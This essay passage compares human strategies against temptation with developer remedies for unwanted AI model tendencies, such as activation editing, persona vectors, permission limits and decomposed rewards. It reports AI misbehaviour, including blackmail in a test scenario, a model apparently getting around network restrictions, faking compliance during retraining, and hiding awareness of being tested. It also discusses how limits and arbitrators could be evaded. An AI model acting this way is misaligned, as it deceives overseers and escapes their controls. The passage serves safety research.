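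A smoker has no answer key to correct, because the cigarettes really were rewarding. They can only add new experiences, which an agent that plans ahead may avoid if it wants to stay as it is. Byrnes, for example, sensibly refuses to try smoking. A stored tendency to write 48 cannot plan ahead, so it is easier to train away. The hardest case would be a model with its own goal that recognised the retraining and gave the desired answers until it was over, because the training would then have little to correct.

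### Resisting an impulse

People who can't unlearn an impulse can try to override it. In a common laboratory test of self-control, people keep a hand in painfully cold water, perhaps for payment, while resisting the urge to pull it out. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide* (2015), argue that giving in can be a reasonable decision. Control takes attention and time that the person could use for something else, so they suggest that the brain compares its benefit with its cost. Both are hard to calculate, so the brain may use rough substitutes:

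net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much better the best available action is than a typical one. Average reward is the reward the person has recently received per unit of time, which indicates what their time is worth.

Suppose a habitual response earns 5 points in one second and a careful choice earns 8 points in three. If the person could otherwise earn 1 point a second, the careful choice is better, because they give up 2 points in the extra two seconds to gain 3. If they could earn 2 points a second, they would give up 4 points, and the habit is better. A person could therefore start giving in to an impulse because their time has become more valuable, even if the impulse is no stronger. The brain may set ω, the weight on innate responses in the pigeon model, in this way. This account also fits the finding that people avoid mental work less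 when someone pays them for it.

An older theory, ego depletion, treats self-control as a limited resource, so someone who has just used it should have less for the next task. The theory dates from 1998 and became very influential, but large replications have not supported it well. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and cast doubt on the theory. Critics replied that its tasks were not typical of depletion research.

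Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet this criticism by asking experts on depletion to suggest the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out the letter "e" in a text, some under instructions that demanded more self-control. The experimenters then measured how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. In the other 16, people wrote a story, with or without difficult rules, and then answered questions that required careful estimation.

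The difference between the two groups' averages was 0.06 standard deviations (d = 0.06), which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around d = 0.3, the size the researchers had specified beforehand.

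A small effect may still exist. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants under rules they had set in advance. When they included everyone, d was 0.08 and statistically significant. In a separate test with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, d was 0.10. The effect also seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. These experiments used short tasks, such as crossing out letters for a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about long exertion, such as resisting cigarettes for a day. But they do provide evidence against the idea that a short effort uses up a store of willpower, and against advice to ration it.

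Self-control is practical because a person can use it without knowing where an impulse came from. They only need to notice the impulse and know what to do instead. But stress strains the mental resources self-control relies on, so it may fail when a person most needs it. Resisting a craving at the moment of choice also comes late if the craving has already influenced the person's plans. For example, it may have led a smoker to a bar where all their friends smoke.

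More self-control is not always better. *Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026) defines self-control as whatever brings behaviour into line with an intention when another motivation competes, and the intention can be a bad one. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a youth called Bruce joins a burglary under pressure from his friends, although he thinks he shouldn't. He is frightened and needs self-control to go through with it, so strengthening his self-control would make the burglary more likely.

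### Weakening a tendency inside a model

Developers can reduce a tendency's influence directly through activation editing. The edit adds a direction, usually the difference between the model's average activity on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it:

edited activity = original activity + strength × direction

An edit with negative strength weakens the behaviour. Weakening "desperate" activity this way eliminated blackmail in Sofroniew and colleagues' test, but the effect is often partial. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, editing reduced the misbehaving model's score from 70.7 to about 55.3. According to the paper, too strong an edit can disrupt the model's output instead of reducing the misbehaviour further. For similar reasons, Anthropic kept its edits to Opus 4.6 at about a tenth of the typical strength of the model's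 activity.

An edit can also fix one problem but only partly fix another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Two methods of editing the model towards honesty reduced that rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, the two edited versions scored 79.4% and 74.6%, compared with 56.3% for the model before the harmful training. Someone who looked only at the honesty test would miss the remaining misalignment.

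It is hard to know beforehand whether an edit will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that edits are more reliable when the examples used to find a direction are consistent with each other, and when the model's activity clearly separates the opposing behaviours. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the model's average activity for each of the two opposing groups of examples barely predicted how well an edit would work. Both results could be right, because two groups can have very different averages and still overlap if each group is widely spread.

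### Persona vectors and their side effects

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Developers can subtract such a vector while a model runs, or add it during training. Training on examples full of flattery normally strengthens whatever makes the model flatter people. If developers add the sycophancy vector during this training, the model already flatters people, so its connections need to change less to fit the examples. Once the developers remove the vector, the model should be less sycophantic than if it had been trained on the same examples without it. Chen's team recommended this method, called preventative steering, because it preserved the model's general knowledge.

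Tang and colleagues tested its side effects on three models. Without steering, training on the examples raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results at the strongest setting. Compliance is the share of successful attempts to get harmful help, given first without steering and then with it.

| Model | Sycophancy left | Compliance, sycophancy training | Hallucination left | Compliance, hallucination training |
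|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector did more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Most of the increase in refusals came at low strengths, at which the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. So the vector's name describes its effect poorly. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may mostly have counteracted damage from the hallucination examples.

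With sycophancy, the largest model improved slightly on one safety test, where its score for harmful help fell from 67% to 61%, but got worse on another, where it complied with 59% of unsafe prompts instead of 42%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed all of these changes. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

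When Tang and colleagues instead subtracted the vectors from the original models as they ran, both traits fell below 6%, except for hallucination in Llama, where the strongest edit cut the text's coherence to 40%. We cannot compare the two methods directly because the original models had much weaker traits.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more systematically. The researchers edited one behaviour at a time in three models and had another AI system score each model on 67 behaviours. They could reliably edit 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. On average, each edit significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random edits changed scores by about 0.007 points.

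Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between elaborate and brief answers. Among the other effects, an edit for thoroughness made one model admit uncertainty more often, but an edit for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Measures of similarity between two directions could not predict this difference, because they give the same result in either order. Developers sometimes check that a direction is unlike the one for refusing harmful requests, but Ong and colleagues found that this check did not show an edit was safe. Their method, which estimates how an edit will spread through the network, correctly predicted whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of cases.

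Editing therefore requires a direction that captures the unwanted tendency and little else, and such directions seem to be rare. Editing doesn't need the model's cooperation, though, and a model that anticipated an edit would have no obvious way to prevent it. But if the unwanted behaviour serves a goal, the model may pursue that goal through behaviour the edit doesn't affect.

### Keeping away from the occasion

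A person who expects to give in to temptation can act beforehand. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account called CARES. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account accepted, but everyone offered the account, including those who declined, was on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who received no offer.

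If the offer helped only the people who accepted it, they became about 27 percentage points (3/0.11) more likely to pass, which is a large effect. But J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* reports that 66% of those who signed up failed to quit. Deposit collectors also frequently visited some of those who signed up, so the money may not account for the whole effect.

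People also have to make the commitment strong enough. In another trial in the Philippines, bank clients could agree to save in regular instalments and choose their own penalty for falling three payments behind. The AEA RCT Registry, a database of economics trials, records that 114 of 423 people accepted. Those who received the offer were more likely to make their planned purchase without borrowing. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 55% of those who accepted defaulted, at a cost of $3.50 to $7 each. They had overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too small to make them save.

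These trials show that precommitment requires people to know how strong the temptation will be, and many don't. They don't have to know why they smoke or overspend. A person who expects to dislike the restriction can also refuse to sign, as 89% of the smokers did, although some of them may not have wanted to quit.

### Treating one choice as many

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed that people can resist temptation by bundling choices, which means treating today's choice as a precedent for later ones. The discounting formula from an earlier section, V = A/(1 + kD), shows why this could work. Suppose that every ten days, a person can choose either 50 pounds immediately or 100 pounds three days later, and that k is 0.5 per day. The table gives the total value today of taking the same option each time.

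| Choices in the bundle | Always take the 50 | Always wait for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The person takes the 50 when considering a single choice. When considering four choices together, they prefer to wait, because waiting looks better in every choice except the immediate one. Bundling the choices would make no difference to an exponential discounter, for whom the ratio between the options' values is the same in every choice.

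The calculation shows only that bundling could work. In practice, people have to believe that today's choice will affect later ones. If a smoker expects to abstain from tomorrow whatever happens today, bundling gives them no reason to refuse one more cigarette now. A smoker can also decide that today is an exception, perhaps because it's their birthday. The better someone is at finding exceptions, the less bundling restrains them.

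### If-then plans

A simpler approach is to decide in advance what to do when a particular cue appears, such as "If I finish lunch, then I will walk round the block". *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average benefit of d = 0.65, which means that a random person with a plan would do better than one without about 68% of the time. A 2024 analysis of 642 tests, reported in The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*, found a benefit of d = 0.36, which lowers that to about 60%. The later estimate is based on far more tests and is still well above the estimates for ego depletion. Plans worked better when people were highly motivated and had rehearsed them.

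To make a good plan, a person has to know which cue comes before the unwanted action. They also have to remember the plan. In the CARES trial, researchers gave some smokers cue cards to help them manage their cravings. More than 99% accepted the cards, but a year later only about 5% reported still using them, and the cards had no effect on quitting.

van Timmeren and de Wit (2023), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, raise the possibility that such plans also make people less flexible, as habits do. Someone who has trained themselves to leave the table after lunch might walk out on a friend who needs to talk.

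### Limiting what a model can do

Developers can limit a model's tasks and permissions to keep it out of situations where it might do harm. If a model sometimes takes destructive actions to finish a job, they can give it a copy of the files instead of the originals, or make it ask a person before it deletes anything. They don't have to know whether a goal, a habit or a mistake causes the deletions, only which actions would do harm. This is a great advantage while researchers still understand little about how these models work internally.

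A limit leaves the cause of the behaviour in place. Unlike a stored response, a model that is trying to finish its task might look for a way round the limit. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network restrictions for this reason. A limit therefore has to cover the other routes to the same outcome, and these become harder to list as models become more capable. A limit also blocks useful work. For example, cutting off a model's internet access to stop it from leaking files also stops it from looking up facts.

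### Changing how the parts are combined

The part of a smoker that wants to quit and the part that craves cigarettes might both do better with a deal than with a daily struggle. Suppose the first part values never smoking at 10, smoking only on Saturdays at 7 and smoking every day at 0, while the second values them at 0, 6 and 10. If each part wins half the time, both average 5. Smoking only on Saturdays gives them 7 and 6.

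However, a deal only works if both sides can keep it. A craving that the smell of tobacco triggers on a Tuesday may not weaken just because Saturday is coming. Bargaining depends more than any other remedy on the part's ability to anticipate the future, so it is useless against a fixed response such as the pigeon's peck. Researchers have found competing features in language models, but a feature that promotes writing "48" can't make or keep a deal.

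Separate rewards are a more realistic option for AI systems. Suppose a model gets 10 points for finishing a task and loses 3 for breaking a restriction. If training uses only the total, finishing the task by breaking the restriction earns 7 points, which is still better than failing. If the system instead learns separate estimates for the task and the restriction, an arbitrator can first reject every action that would break the restriction and then choose the most useful of the rest. Developers can also see which estimate favoured a bad action. As with Q-decomposition, each estimate must account for what the whole agent will do later.

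This design fails if the estimate of what the restriction permits is wrong. The arbitrator looks for the most useful action among those that seem permissible, so it will tend to find harmful actions that only seem permissible because of errors in the estimate. The problem gets worse if the part that pursues the task can predict which actions the other part will reject.

An arbitrator could also give more influence to whichever part has been more reliable. In the triangle problem, this should favour the algebra over the stored answer. But if the arbitrator was trained on the same wrong answer key, it would learn to favour the stored answer, 48, so reliability has to be measured with an independent check.

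Arbitration can also go wrong in people and animals. Boureau and colleagues describe learned helplessness, in which a person or animal that repeatedly faces situations it cannot control becomes passive even where acting would help. In their formula, the brain's estimate of controllability has become too low, so it stops putting effort into control. The ability to choose well may still be intact, in which case the remedy is to correct the estimate, for instance through experiences in which acting makes a difference.

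### Matching the remedy to the part

The remedies have different strengths depending on whether the part has a fixed response, different information or a different goal.

| Remedy | Fixed response | Different information | Different goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the training | Works if the response can change | Works if the part can learn the missing fact | Uncertain if the agent can avoid the training or pretend it has worked |
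| Reduce the weight | Works while the reduction lasts | Removes correct warnings along with false ones | May lead the agent to use other means |
| Avoid the occasion | Works if the trigger is known | Prevents the error but does not correct it | Encourages the agent to look for a way round |
| Change the combination | Can limit the response but not bargain with it | Works if the arbitrator knows which part is better informed | May allow a deal |

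Developers often won't know which column applies, so limiting permissions is a sensible first step because it requires the least knowledge of the cause. While the limits are in place, researchers can use something like a devaluation test to find out whether the behaviour serves a goal. If it does, they should expect workarounds; otherwise, correcting the training is more likely to be enough.

### When the warning disappears and the cause remains

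Several of these remedies may remove the signs of a conflict without resolving it. If Anthropic had penalised Opus 4.6 for writing in capital letters and blaming demons, the model might have learned to submit 48 calmly, and the wrong answer key would have been much harder to find.

Anthropic's experiment that weakened Opus 4.6's recognition of tests gives some evidence for this concern. After the edit, the model almost stopped saying that it was being tested in the blackmail scenario. The researchers then had an activation oracle describe the model's activity at 50 random tokens from each response. Its descriptions mentioned a test less often than before, but still fairly often. So the edit reduced the model's internal awareness of the test much less than it reduced what the model said about it. The measure may exaggerate the remaining awareness, because it counted a response if even one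 of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

For a similar reason, Anthropic tried not to let rewards during reinforcement learning depend directly on what Opus 4.6 wrote in its private reasoning. A technical error caused them to do so in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. If a model gets more reward for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning without changing how it chooses its actions. The reasoning would then be less informative to people who read it to find problems.

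The objection to suppressing signs of conflict does not apply to every sign. Someone who knows that flying is safe loses little by taking a sedative before a flight, because their fear is not useful evidence about the plane. Suppressing a sign is most dangerous when nobody knows its cause. Developers can reduce the danger by setting aside some measurements that the remedy does not use. If they train a model to stop contradicting itself, for example, they should test it on problems that were left out of the training and whose answers someone has checked by hand.
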